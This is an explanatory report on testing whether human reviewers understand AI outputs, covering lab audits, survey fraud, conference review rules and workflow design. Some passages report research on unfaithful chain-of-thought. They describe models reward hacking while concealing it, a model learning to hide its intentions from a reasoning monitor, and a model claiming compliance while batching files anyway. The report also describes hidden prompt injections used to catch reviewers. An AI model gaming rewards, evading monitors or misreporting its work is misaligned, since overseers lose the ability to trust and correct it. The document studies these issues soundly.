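Using an AI examiner would save much less time in a comprehension audit, because auditors spend most of their hours preparing. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would spend 66 of their 1,000 hours in meetings, so replacing them there would save under 7% of their time. The rules also require humans to run the meeting.

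Before the three models saw one another's assessments, they gave identical scores on 29% of the ratings in the first group and 49% in the second. Afterwards, they did so on 74% and 86%, but only the earlier figures measure independent agreement. Three graders using a five-point scale are less likely to give identical scores than two auditors using three grades, but the figures still show how much disagreement discussion can hide. The instructor's own marks for the first group were closest to those of the most lenient model, though he accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. Nobody regraded the examinations blind, so the trial shows that AI can run them cheaply and grade them fairly consistently, but not that the grades were right.

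Among students who answered the surveys, 70% in the first group and 66% in the second agreed that the examination tested their actual understanding, while 83% and 63% found it more stressful than a written one. Some of the stress was avoidable, because in the first group the agent asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns and interrupted students' thinking with "Are you there?" A software check reduced the share of turns with multiple questions to 11%, but the interruptions continued. One international student had trouble "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than with the material. The length of an examination was a poor guide to what the student knew. In the first group, the student with the shortest examination, at 9 minutes, scored 19 out of 20, and the student with the longest, at 41 minutes, scored 12.

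The agent was supposed to pick one of eight cases at random, but during the first six days it chose the same case in 6 of 7 examinations. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used ordinary code to draw the cases for the second group, and auditors who want a random sample should do the same. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also concede that they could not fully prevent a student from repeating answers that another AI system fed into an earpiece. Holding the audit with everyone in one room would make that harder.

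### Licensing the person or examining the work

In the United States, people who operate a nuclear power reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires them to pass a written examination and an operating test. Bodkin and colleagues cite the commission's examination standards as a precedent for reports that verify what people understand.

| | Operator's licence | Comprehension audit |
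|---|---|---|
| Who must show understanding | One person | The team as a group |
| What it concerns | Running a reactor safely | One finished contribution |
| When it happens | Before the person does the job alone | After the team has done the work |
| What failure prevents | That person's work as an operator | Releases that depend on the contribution |
| What success leaves open | Whether she understood a particular decision last week | Whether the team understands its next project |

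At the insurer, a licensing examination would test claims officers on its policies, while an auditor would talk with an officer about the spinal injection denial. An officer could pass either one and fail the other. Licensing examinations are easier to standardise because examiners can use similar scenarios for many candidates, whereas auditors have to write new questions for every contribution.

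### Can auditors be both expert and independent?

The auditors need to know as much as the researchers they question, and most people with that knowledge already work for a lab or might want to. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations could do the job and that those few depend on the labs for access and sometimes for income. They propose rotating auditors, banning conflicts of interest and having an outside body oversee their work. The strongest protection they suggest is a law requiring each lab to undergo audits by someone it did not choose.

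For now, AI companies decide whether to let auditors in. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues regard those promises as a natural basis for comprehension audits, although neither promise includes testing what staff understand. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The assessors' work concerns the models and safeguards.

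Apollo Research's terms for assessing OpenAI would badly weaken a comprehension audit, where employees' answers are the main evidence. OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), so it could choose those who explain their work best. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, thezvi reports, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused.

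Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

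Critics could also object that audits would make researchers scapegoats for a pace their managers set. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team is responsible as a group, only for what it can reasonably understand, and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. This protects staff better than an individual quiz score would. But if a failed audit delays an important release, a rule about performance reviews won't stop everyone in the company from knowing which team caused the delay.

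The hardest objection to answer is that a lab that pauses a release loses time to rivals that don't conduct audits, so it has a reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues answer that public reports would make this visible and that a lab's leaders have their own reasons to fear losing track of what they are building. They concede that rules binding every lab would work better. Their own procedure shows why, since it makes research and engineering leaders responsible for enforcing the pause, even though they may be the people who most want the release. The auditors only monitor whether the leaders enforce it.

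### What a pilot could find out

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with no power to stop a release. Two external auditors would spend two weeks learning about the lab and then conduct about two audits a week, totalling at least 22 in three months. If 10% of contributions would fail, the auditors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Since failures might be too rare to analyse, the auditors would also count minor gaps in the teams' knowledge.

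If the auditors found almost no gaps, the lab couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limitation, but a lab could reduce it with a comparison like the one for quiz questions, which are tested on people who saw only the output. It could have some researchers spend the notice period studying a contribution they had never worked on, then take the same examination from auditors who don't know them. If these researchers passed as often as the people who did the work, the notice would be too long or the questions too easy.

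## Why can a reviewer pass a check without understanding?

An employer who gives a comprehension check has to infer a reviewer's understanding from her behavior. That inference can fail even if the questions are good and the reviewer isn't guessing. An AI system may have answered for her, or she may believe she understands something when she doesn't. She may be able to repeat an argument that she can't judge. And even if she understands every step on the screen, those steps may not be what produced the output she is reviewing.

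### An AI system can take the test

Many researchers who pay people to take online surveys include attention checks, questions that anyone who has read the text should get right. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, had an AI agent take 20 such checks, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Nine of the 20 checks tested reading comprehension.

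The agent could also answer questions about a short text, such as one describing two responses to an epidemic that threatened 600 people. With the first response, 400 people would certainly die. The second was a gamble between saving everyone and saving nobody. When asked which response had the more certain effect, the agent picked the first and gave the right reason. A claims officer's quiz about five steps of reasoning is not much harder than this question.

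Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how often people use one. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey with built-in AI detection tests on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five best tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed.

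According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific found less AI use, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the threat, though one of the paper's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. In both sets of figures, the rate is far higher for Mechanical Turk than for Prolific, so the risk seems to depend a good deal on how a platform recruits people.

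An employer knows who its reviewers are, so it has less reason to worry about an agent posing as one. But a real reviewer can still pass a check by getting AI to help with the answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, and this seems to be common. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 people in which nearly a third of the Prolific users said they had used a language model for some of their survey work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had an innocent reason.

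### What conferences found when they looked

Peer review is closer to reviewing AI outputs than a survey is. An expert reads somebody else's argument and writes an assessment that other people rely on. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026, divided its reviewers between two rules on AI use. One banned AI entirely. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

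The organisers hid instructions in the papers where a language model would read them but a person normally wouldn't, telling the model to put certain phrases in the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to use no AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one at 0.0001. They concede that the method may catch only the most careless users, and they did not judge the quality of the reviews.

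*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from an anonymous survey after the conference. Of the responding reviewers under the total ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. Of those under the looser rule, 36.5% reported at least one use it expressly prohibited. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

Kim and colleagues also ran the reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written. The estimated rate of rule-breaking is therefore about 1% from the hidden instructions, 22.5% from the survey and nearly half from Pangram. None of these is likely to be the true rate. The hidden instructions missed anyone who took a little care, and the 1,486 survey respondents were volunteers. Detectors often class a person's own writing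 as AI-written if AI has polished it, though polishing also broke this rule. An insurer that used only hidden instructions would badly underestimate the problem.

The conference also tested whether the rule affected the reviews. Among papers and reviewers for whom either rule was acceptable, the organisers assigned one at random. Acceptance rates under the two rules differed by half a percentage point, and average scores by 0.01. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

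This experiment compared two rules on AI use, so it did not directly compare reviewers who used AI with reviewers who didn't. But the rules did change behaviour, since 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule reported using AI, against 22.5% under the ban. Despite that gap, the ratings were almost the same under both rules. Much of the AI use was polishing, so the reviewers' judgement may have been their own. Still, a manager should not expect to be good at recognising AI help from her officers' explanations.

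Hidden traps can also mislead reviewers and make them feel distrusted. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed them and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

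Employees in ordinary workplaces are unlikely to be more disciplined. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

A complete ban could also do harm, because AI can help a reviewer understand. Two-thirds of the ICML reviewers who reported how they used AI said they used it to understand the paper, and the two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the assistant about its code did very well on the quiz. The insurer has more reason to ban AI while an officer is answering questions than while she is studying. The rules for comprehension audits likewise ban it during answering.

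### Why people think they understand

A reviewer who answers without any help can still be wrong about how much she knows. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, they describe experiments that worked roughly like this:

1. People rated how well they understood various devices, such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, on a scale from 1 to 7.
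2. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices work.
3. They rated their understanding of those devices again.
4. They answered a question about a critical part of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

People lowered their ratings after they tried to write an explanation and found that they couldn't fill in the steps. Nobody had told them they were wrong. The first participants were graduate students at Yale, so a good education didn't prevent them from overrating their understanding.

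Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults assess their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories far more accurately than their understanding of explanations. A claims officer can therefore probably tell whether she knows the procedure for issuing a denial, but she is a less reliable judge of whether she understands why a particular denial follows from the policy.

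Specialists may have the same problem in their own fields. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that scientists may confuse the two. Both arguments rely on other people's experiments, so they give a reason to test experts but don't settle how large the effect is among them.

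Showing an AI's reasoning could easily make the illusion of understanding worse. Rozenblit and Keil found this illusion strongest for things with visible mechanisms, and suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Similarly, five numbered steps seem clear to a reviewer while they are on the screen, and she may not notice how little she could reconstruct once they are hidden.

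This makes self-certification a weak check. Many approval screens could include a box that reads "I have read and understood the reasoning", and an honest officer would tick it. The insurer would then have a record only of her confidence, which she might have had before she read step 1.

Asking her to explain the denial is better because she may discover the gap herself, and somebody else can read what she wrote. But a drop in her confidence afterwards is hard to interpret. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. An officer who feels less sure after writing about the denial may therefore have found a gap in her understanding of it, or she may just feel humbler in general.

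If the second possibility is right, one hard explanation at the start of a shift could make an officer more cautious about every file that follows, and it would take much less time than 300 explanations. That is speculation, though, because Rozenblit and Keil measured how people rated their own understanding, not whether they went on to catch more errors. In either case, the insurer should grade the explanation and ignore the self-rating.

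### A correct summary of a wrong argument

Suppose the claims officer does write an explanation of the spinal injection denial, without AI and without looking at the panel:

"The policy covers the injection after six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient has had four, and no exception applies, so the request fails. Two more weeks would change the decision."

This is a good summary. She has found the rule and the key fact, and worked out a consequence that none of the five steps mentions. But the patient has had seven weeks of physiotherapy, three of them at the second clinic.

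| What she wrote | Does it match the system's reasoning? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy requires six weeks | Yes | Yes |
| The patient has had four weeks | Yes | No, seven |
| No exception applies | Yes | Yes |
| The request fails | Yes | No |
| Two more weeks would change the decision | Yes | No, the patient already qualifies |

The reviewer's summary will score five out of five if the marker compares it with the displayed reasoning, but only two if it is compared with the policy and the patient's file.

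Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The officer has shown that she can follow a valid argument, but not that she checked whether it is sound. She couldn't have checked that from the five steps alone, because they don't include the letter that refutes step 3.

Experts can also write at length about an argument without noticing that it fails. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Conference reviewers have to assess a paper as well as describe it, so even people who are asked for a judgment can miss a flaw. This one may have been very hard to find. But asking for an accurate summary of the paper's claims would not have distinguished the reviewer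 who found it from the other 78.

In normal work, the insurer can't easily tell whether an officer checks premises, because most recommendations are right. If 2% of them are wrong, an officer who understands each argument but never checks a premise will still reach the correct decision, and write a true explanation, 98 times in 100. Only when a recommendation is wrong will her results differ from those of a colleague who checks, so planted errors test for checking in a way that explanations of ordinary files don't.

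With a weakest-step question, the insurer asks the officer what she would check. On ordinary files, it can also ask what she did check and what that showed. If she answers "the first clinic's attendance sheet, four weeks," she has checked a premise but missed the letter. Her answer still lets a senior colleague see where she looked and ask about other clinics.

### The reasoning on the screen may not be the reason

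Displayed reasoning may be unfaithful as well as mistaken. It is *faithful* if it reports the factors that led the model to its output. Even a correct argument can be unfaithful, because a model can write a good justification that leaves out what swayed it. For this reason, Lim and colleagues do not treat the reasoning they showed to participants as a record of the model's computation. They cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models began to favour A and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

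Researchers can test for such omissions without looking inside the model:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that gave a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

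In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting an artificial influence such as a hint from a professor. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The measured rate of this behaviour was 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

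The same Claude model looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly consistent in the other, but the two figures measure different things. Chen's team counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin's counted contradictions across all kinds of ordinary comparisons. Neither figure measures the share of insurance denials whose stated grounds leave out something important. The models are also well over a year old, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current systems.

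A model's account of what it did can be as unreliable as its account of why it did it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open each file in a set individually. Under the default wording, none did so in 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times, then processed the files in a batch anyway. Compliance rose to about 75% when the models no longer had the tools to batch the files.

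Nine people who read only the models' text did not correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin also argues mathematically that nobody can detect such behaviour from text alone. This seems too strong, because an agent that quotes a detail from the last file gives some evidence that it opened the file. The raters' result is also hard to interpret, since people who distrusted every session would have scored zero on the compliant ones too. The work is a preprint by one author and covers older models, but Shin's remedy is sensible. Separate software records which files the agent opened, and somebody compares that record with the agent's claims. If step 4 of the denial depends on a check of every exception, the record can show whether the system opened the page that lists them.

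AI companies also use displayed reasoning for *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a person or another AI system checks a model's intermediate reasoning for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks much better than one that had only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

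"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the benefits and limits of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Monitoring can be useful even if that reasoning doesn't fully reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to work out a long and difficult plan without writing some of it down. Different training methods could remove that advantage. At present, suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

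Unfaithful reasoning is a limited problem for the claims officer because she can check the argument on its merits. If the policy requires six weeks, the complete file shows four, and no exception applies, the denial is correct under the policy, whatever led the system to recommend it. But she can't learn from the text what influenced the recommendation without appearing in the argument.

Hidden influences matter more when the policy leaves room for judgement. Suppose the policy makes an exception for "significant weakness in the leg", and the doctor's notes are ambiguous. The system could write a reasonable case for either decision, and the price of the injection might determine which it writes. Each denial would be defensible on its own, but patients who needed expensive treatment would be denied more often.

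An officer can't discover this from one file, however well she understands it. The insurer could discover it by running 200 ambiguous files through the system twice, changing only the price. If the system recommended 60 denials at the low price and 90 at the high one, the price was affecting its decisions, even if it appeared in none of the arguments. A comprehension check should therefore test whether an officer can tell if the argument justifies the denial. She can't know why the system produced it, and she could pass a question about that by repeating the system's own account.

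### What a pass is worth

The first three weaknesses all let people pass a check without understanding. Suppose that 60 of an insurer's 100 reviewers understand the reasoning they approve, and that 90% of those who understand it pass a check, along with 40% of those who don't. Then 54 reviewers who understand pass, and so do 16 who don't. Of the 70 who pass, 54 understand, so passing the check raises the probability that a reviewer understands from 60% to 77%.

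Now suppose that AI help lets 95% of the second group pass, which is 38 people instead of 16. Then 92 people pass in total, and only 54 of them, or 59%, understand. A pass leaves the insurer slightly less confident that a reviewer understands than it was before the check.

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

probability of understanding after a pass = (u × a) / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

Here *u* is the share of reviewers who understand, *a* is the share of them who pass, and *b* is the share of the others who pass. A pass is evidence of understanding only if *a* is larger than *b*. In the second case, *a* is 90% and *b* is 95%, so a pass is evidence against understanding. Six of the eight people who fail understand the reasoning, so the insurer would have more reason to trust those who fail than those who pass.

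That is an extreme case, in which everyone who doesn't understand uses AI and nobody else does. The next table shows the results for different shares of the 40 getting help, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Share of those who don't understand who use AI | Share of them who pass | Understands, given a pass | Understands, given a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 77% | 20% |
| 22.5% | 52% | 72% | 24% |
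| 50% | 68% | 67% | 32% |
| 91% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% | 59% | 75% |

The second row uses the share of ICML reviewers who admitted breaking the ban, and the check is still fairly useful at that level. It becomes useless when the share reaches about 91%, because reviewers who understand and reviewers who don't then pass equally often. If the reviewers who understand also used AI and passed 95% of the time, a pass would be useless rather than misleading, because everyone would have the same chance of passing.

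A tick box has the same defect even without AI. If everyone ticks it, *a* and *b* are both 100%, and the insurer still knows only that 60% of its reviewers understand. An explanation task that accepts any accurate summary is a little better. If understanding includes being able to judge the argument, and 80% of the people who can't judge it can still summarise it, a pass raises the probability that a reviewer understands from 60% to 63%.

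A second check helps only if a reviewer who passes the first without understanding could still fail the second. Passing two independent checks, each with the original 90% and 40% pass rates, would raise the probability that the reviewer understands to 88%. But a reviewer who had AI answer the quiz can also have it write the explanation, in which case the second pass would add almost no evidence.

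All the pass rates in these examples are invented, and an employer needs its own. The hardest to obtain is *b*, because an employer doesn't know which reviewers don't understand. An insurer can estimate it by giving the check to experienced officers who have seen only the output. This is how it would test whether quiz questions can be guessed, except that the officers should be able to use every tool reviewers have at their desks, including AI. If most of them pass, the insurer should not count a pass as evidence of comprehension.

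## How can comprehension checks be built into a review workflow?

An organisation that wants to use comprehension checks has to decide which items get one, when in the review to give it, and how to make time for it. Suppose two claims officers at the insurer share 500 files a day, including the request for the spinal injection. Each works eight hours, so they have a little under two minutes per file.

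### One denial from start to finish

1. *Sort by risk.* The software puts the file among the day's 20 high-risk ones because the AI system recommends refusing a costly treatment.
2. *Judge first.* The officer sees the doctor's request, the policy and the patient's file, but not the recommendation. She records "cover", "deny" or "unsure", and the fact that decides it.
3. *Show the reasoning with its sources.* The recommendation appears beside her note, and each of the five steps links to the page it relies on. The screen also lists every document in the file that no step cites.
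4. *Ask.* The software asks which step she doubts most and what she checked it against.
5. *Record.* It saves her first judgement, her answer and any change of mind, along with the version of the recommendation she saw.
6. *Decide.* She approves the denial, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague.

This gives the officer two good chances to find the second clinic's letter. She may come across it while making up her own mind, and if she doesn't, it appears in the list of uncited documents. Links alone wouldn't help her find it, because they lead only to pages the system used.

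Sorting recommendations by risk should follow written rules about cost, urgency and whether a mistake can be undone. If the AI system sorted its own recommendations, it could easily label a file it had misread as low-risk. Programmers already sort AI-written changes informally. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. If the automated tests passed, 74% were likely to accept a low-risk AI-written clean-up without further explanation, but only 5% would do so for security-sensitive code.

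The three decisions should take about the same effort. If a rejection requires a page of reasons and an approval takes one click, a tired officer will tend to approve. If an officer first wrote "cover" and now wants to approve the denial, she should name the document that changed her mind.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers that makes the second step compulsory. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it gives the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their comments.

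The paper doesn't test whether judging before seeing the AI's answer helps reviewers. Its demonstration simulates the review of a single research paper, from setting up the criteria to displaying the AI's scores, and it reports no results from human reviewers. The experiment by Buçinca and her colleagues is better evidence because it tested deciding first as one of three designs for reducing overreliance.

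Reviewers who judge a file before seeing the AI's output still have to review it by hand, and an insurer can't spare the time to do that for 500 files. It could require this step only for the 20 high-risk files and ask only for a provisional decision and the fact behind it. A reviewer can type "Cover, seven weeks of physiotherapy" in seconds, although finding the length of treatment in the file takes longer.

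### Thirty-three hours or three

Suppose the extra steps add four minutes to each file that gets a check.

| Files checked | Checks per day | Extra time per day | Share of the two officers' 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 500 | 33.3 hours | 208% |
| 20 high-risk files and a random 5% of the other 480 | 44 | 2.9 hours | 18% |
| 20 high-risk files only | 20 | 1.3 hours | 8% |

Checking everything would take twice the officers' working day before they had reviewed anything. The second option is feasible but would still take three hours. Without extra staff, the average time left to review a file would fall from 115 seconds to 94, and the checks could cause the hurried reviewing they are meant to detect. Marking the answers, at a minute each, would also take a senior officer 44 minutes a day.

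Sampling leaves 456 files a day unchecked. Suppose an update makes the system mishandle 10 of the low-risk files every day. The chance that the 5% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, on the first day. It rises to 92% after five days, but by then about 47 of the 50 mishandled files will have gone through unchecked. These figures assume that a check always reveals the fault in a mishandled file. Random sampling therefore detects recurring faults well but gives any particular patient little protection.

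The sample also tests the sorting. If the 24 random files regularly include cases that belonged in the high-risk group, the rules need changing.

The officers still have to review all 500 files, because spot checks do not count as human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. The sampling applies only to the comprehension checks.

### Software projects want a human who can explain the change

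At the insurer, an AI system writes the recommendation and the officer is the only person involved. A software project often has two people to choose from: the developer who had an AI agent write the change and the colleague who reviews it. Many open-source projects place the duty on the developer.

*We Permit the Use of AI* (Hora, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. Projects are still changing their rules, and had already revised half of the 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora tracked.

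Some projects require contributors to understand the code they submit. LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before they ask others to review it. They should also be able to answer questions about their work during the review. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes two stricter rules. Contributors to Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, should be able to "explain every line of the code". The policy for Ghostty, a terminal program, requires the human involved to "fully understand all code".

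The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy requires the person who submits a change to review all AI-generated code, comply with the licence rules, sign the change and take full responsibility for it. These duties don't include explaining the change. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line, which records which AI tool was used but doesn't show whether anyone understood the code.

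None of these quoted rules includes a test, so a contributor's claim to understand every line goes unchecked until a reviewer asks about a particular line.

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.6% of respondents said that if they suspected a newcomer had submitted AI-written code and had little commitment to the project, they would require the newcomer to demonstrate understanding of the code before they reviewed it. Respondents also judged newcomers more by what they did during the review than by their reputation. A professional response to initial feedback was highly influential for 82.4%, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that AI has made it easy to produce a fluent description, but that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change. This distinction is reasonable for now, though a contributor can also paste the feedback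 into an AI system.

However, an explanation rarely decides whether reviewers approve a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a companion paper that appears to draw on the same 239 people, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have verified a change enough to approve it.

| What convinces the reviewer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
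| Reasoning through all the critical cases herself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the author, or from the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but explanations ranked well below the reviewer's own reasoning in both columns. Reviewers seem to use an explanation mainly to decide whether a change deserves their time. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block it until somebody resolved the doubt if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had.

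A team should check the developer's understanding first. He saved time by using AI, and he can fix what he doesn't understand before a colleague spends time on it. But he also wants the change accepted and may confidently explain a mistake. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, agent-written changes were also nearly twice as likely as human-written ones to be reviewed only by the developer responsible for them. For risky changes, such as those to security-sensitive code, the team should therefore check a second reviewer's understanding as well.

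### Who writes the questions, and when should they appear?

The AI system that wrote the denial can easily write questions about it, but the questions are likely to miss whatever the system missed when it wrote the denial. Wang, Yang and colleagues similarly argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence that the code is right.

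A different AI model may have different blind spots, though the models in Park's study also had trouble noticing omissions. The safest default is a fixed question written by people, such as "Which document did you check, and what did it show?" It needs no AI-written answer key and works for any file. A second model could then make the question more specific. The insurer would give this model the policy and the patient's file, without the first system's reasoning, and ask which facts decide the case. If the second model listed seven weeks of physiotherapy and the first system listed four, the software would ask the officer about the difference.

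Timing involves a similar trade-off. A question before approval can still change the officer's mind, and she can change it without embarrassment. Asking after approval gives better evidence of what she had worked out unprompted, but she may defend her decision.

The insurer can ask questions both before and after approval. On the 20 high-risk files, where preventing a mistake matters most, the question should come before approval. On the 24 random files, it should come after the reviewer clicks "Approve" but before the letter goes out. If the random questions came earlier, she would know as soon as she opened a file without one that she wouldn't be questioned on it.

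### What should happen after a wrong answer?

The software should hold the file and send it to another officer. This protects the patient, and if the first officer was right, the insurer loses only a few minutes.

Consequences for the officer require much more evidence. With 44 checks a day, each officer faces about 22. If a competent officer gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time, she will fail about two checks a day and has a 90% chance of failing at least one. If a single failure led to retraining, nearly every officer would be sent in the first week.

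Patterns of failure are more useful than a single failed check. If both officers fail on the same kind of file, the insurer should first look at the screen, the wording of the policy and the question itself. If one officer fails far more often than her colleague on similar files over several weeks, she should get practice with feedback. Reassignment makes sense if practice doesn't help or if she is much better at another kind of file, but not as a way to avoid fixing a workload that nobody could handle.

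The reviewers in Rahman's survey also preferred remedies that let contributors try again. Only 12.6% would close a newcomer's change because it looked like unmodified AI output. Rahman and colleagues recommend explaining what is missing and letting the contributor reopen the change with better evidence. An officer who fails a check should likewise be told what her answer lacked.

### Reviewers get used to things

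*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

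Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the pattern, but they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

Agarwal's data seem to conflict with this, because the share of agent-written changes that no human reviewed was falling. Both trends can be real, since a project may review more of its changes while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. In Rahman's survey, 61.1% of respondents said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes, which is also hard to reconcile with Yu's finding that reviewers approved such changes more and more readily. The two studies cover different people and periods, but people may also describe themselves as stricter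 in a questionnaire than they are at work.

An employer probably can't detect habituation from the wording of comments. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed comments from the same set of reviewers and found no steady decline in four measures, including variety of vocabulary and technical detail. A program that compared subtler features of the text distinguished later comments from earlier ones with a balanced accuracy of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

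Yu's reviewers were getting used to AI-written code rather than to comprehension questions, but an officer who saw the same question on all 250 of her daily files would very likely stop thinking about it. At 22 questions a day, she is more likely to take each one seriously, particularly if the questions vary and the insurer drops those that always get the same answer.

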